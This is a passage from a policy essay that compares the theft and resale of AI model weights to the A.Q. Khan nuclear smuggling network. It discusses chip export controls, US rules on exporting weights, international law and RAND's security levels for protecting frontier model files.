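Chips are the nearest equivalent to centrifuge parts, and chip smugglers use some of the Khan network's methods. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes American cases involving front companies and falsified end-user statements. The penalties are far heavier than in Khan's day. A Dutch court fined Khan's friend Henk Slebos about €9,000, while Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design tools, faced combined penalties of $140 million. According to the US government, Cadence had reason to know that one of its customers was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology.

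The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone there might divert them, but largely exempts American-owned companies. Firms in two of these countries, Malaysia and Singapore, took part in Khan's Libyan order. By contrast, Miller & Chevalier report that a July 2026 rule gave more favourable treatment to the United Arab Emirates, where Khan's network had its trading hub.

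The rule also requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A buyer of stolen weights who rented one eight-chip server would use about 1 per cent of that. The rule could hinder a company that wants to train a frontier model, but this part of it would not affect a small buyer.

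Even when customs officers find smuggled AI chips, they learn little about stolen weights, because the chips could be for a free model, a university or a video service. By contrast, thousands of tubes of a special steel pointed to enrichment because the country they were going to had no use for them except in centrifuges.

Sanctions would mostly come after the damage, as they did for Operation Zero, which had already bought and resold Williams's tools. The threat of sanctions could be more useful if it made the leaders of a state that had stolen weights watch their own engineers. In 2003 George Tenet got Musharraf's attention by showing him Pakistani blueprints that should have been in a vault. A government that wanted to confront a state over leaked weights in the same way would have to prove that the leak came from there, and the developer's fingerprint would identify only the company that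 trained the model.

### The law on exporting weights

American export law had a category for model weights for less than two years, and the government never enforced it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply in full, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. A November 2026 rule removed the category from the regulations, according to Morrison Foerster.

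On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, partly because it treated remote use of a model as an export. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions. Four days later Anthropic said the restrictions had been lifted, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed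 that neither model needed a licence any longer.

The United States therefore has no standing export category for weights, though the department could try another order aimed at a particular company. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau has long counted sending software code abroad as an export, but not letting foreigners use software on an American server if they cannot download it. If the same approach applied to models, selling the weights file abroad would count as an export, but selling the model's answers would not.

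An export control on weights might help prosecutors after a resale, even though a spy would not apply for a licence and stealing trade secrets is already a crime. American export rules cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another, so they could apply to the engineer who sold a copy and to any broker who helped. Dutch prosecutors lost their case against VDT, the company that sold Khan steel tubes, because the rules did not clearly cover the goods. A specific rule on weights would remove that defence, but the United States would still have to get custody of the defendant.

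Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw private trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it was not written to cover AI models. An equivalent for weights would require a state that stole them to make it a crime for its own engineers to sell them. Pakistan passed a comparable law on nuclear exports only after Khan's confession. It is unclear whether any binding international rule requires states to ban the sale of stolen weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that each state let another party verify that its weights are secure against insiders. That might suit states that trained their own models, but a state hiding a theft could hardly agree to an inspection that might expose it.

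### Stopping the first theft

All these measures try to limit the damage after a state has the weights. Preventing the original theft would be more effective than any of them, if AI companies could do it, because the state would then have no insiders who could sell the weights, and nobody would have to rely on its ability to supervise those insiders.

In a 2024 study, RAND described five levels of security for AI model weights, from Level 1, which can stop amateurs, to Level 5, which can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. RAND warned that adequate protection would need far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

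Progress since then looks uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly RAND's Level 3, while others have made no public security commitments. Developers may also commit to protections they don't yet have in place. The assessments Mehta reported this year put both OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3.

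In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) recommended to the US Congress that frontier AI be secured with established practices such as layered defences, access controls, test break-ins and constant monitoring. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. These practices would make theft harder for criminals and many insiders, but they may not be enough against a capable state. The Cipher Brief reports that some experts think today's commercial security products and practices cannot protect any internet-connected system from such a state.

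The main objection to relying on prevention is that no laboratory is known to be able to withstand a top-tier state. *AI Security Priorities* calls defending against such a state one of the hardest problems in AI security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would take years. A capable state that really wants a particular model this year can probably get it.

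The objection is correct about the most capable states, but weaker security is still useful. If only two or three states can steal a model, fewer groups of insiders might sell it. Delay also helps, because a stolen model loses its value quickly. With the invented figures used earlier, a one-month delay would cut the value of a copy with a three-month lead from $13 million to $8 million.

A company that fails to stop a theft can still help by noticing it quickly. The Dutch government held no proper inquiry into Khan until 1979, more than three years after he left. An AI company that knew which file was stolen and when could warn its government while the model was still worth selling. Investigators would then know which model's fingerprint to look for and which state's engineers to watch.

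Companies could start with the models they don't sell. RAND notes that a commercial model is difficult to isolate because it has to be available online. A developer could keep an internal model in fewer places, away from the internet, and let far fewer people read the file. This would inconvenience the company's own researchers, especially if they relied on the model for their daily work, but it is probably worth it because unreleased models are the ones a state would most want to steal and a buyer would pay most for.
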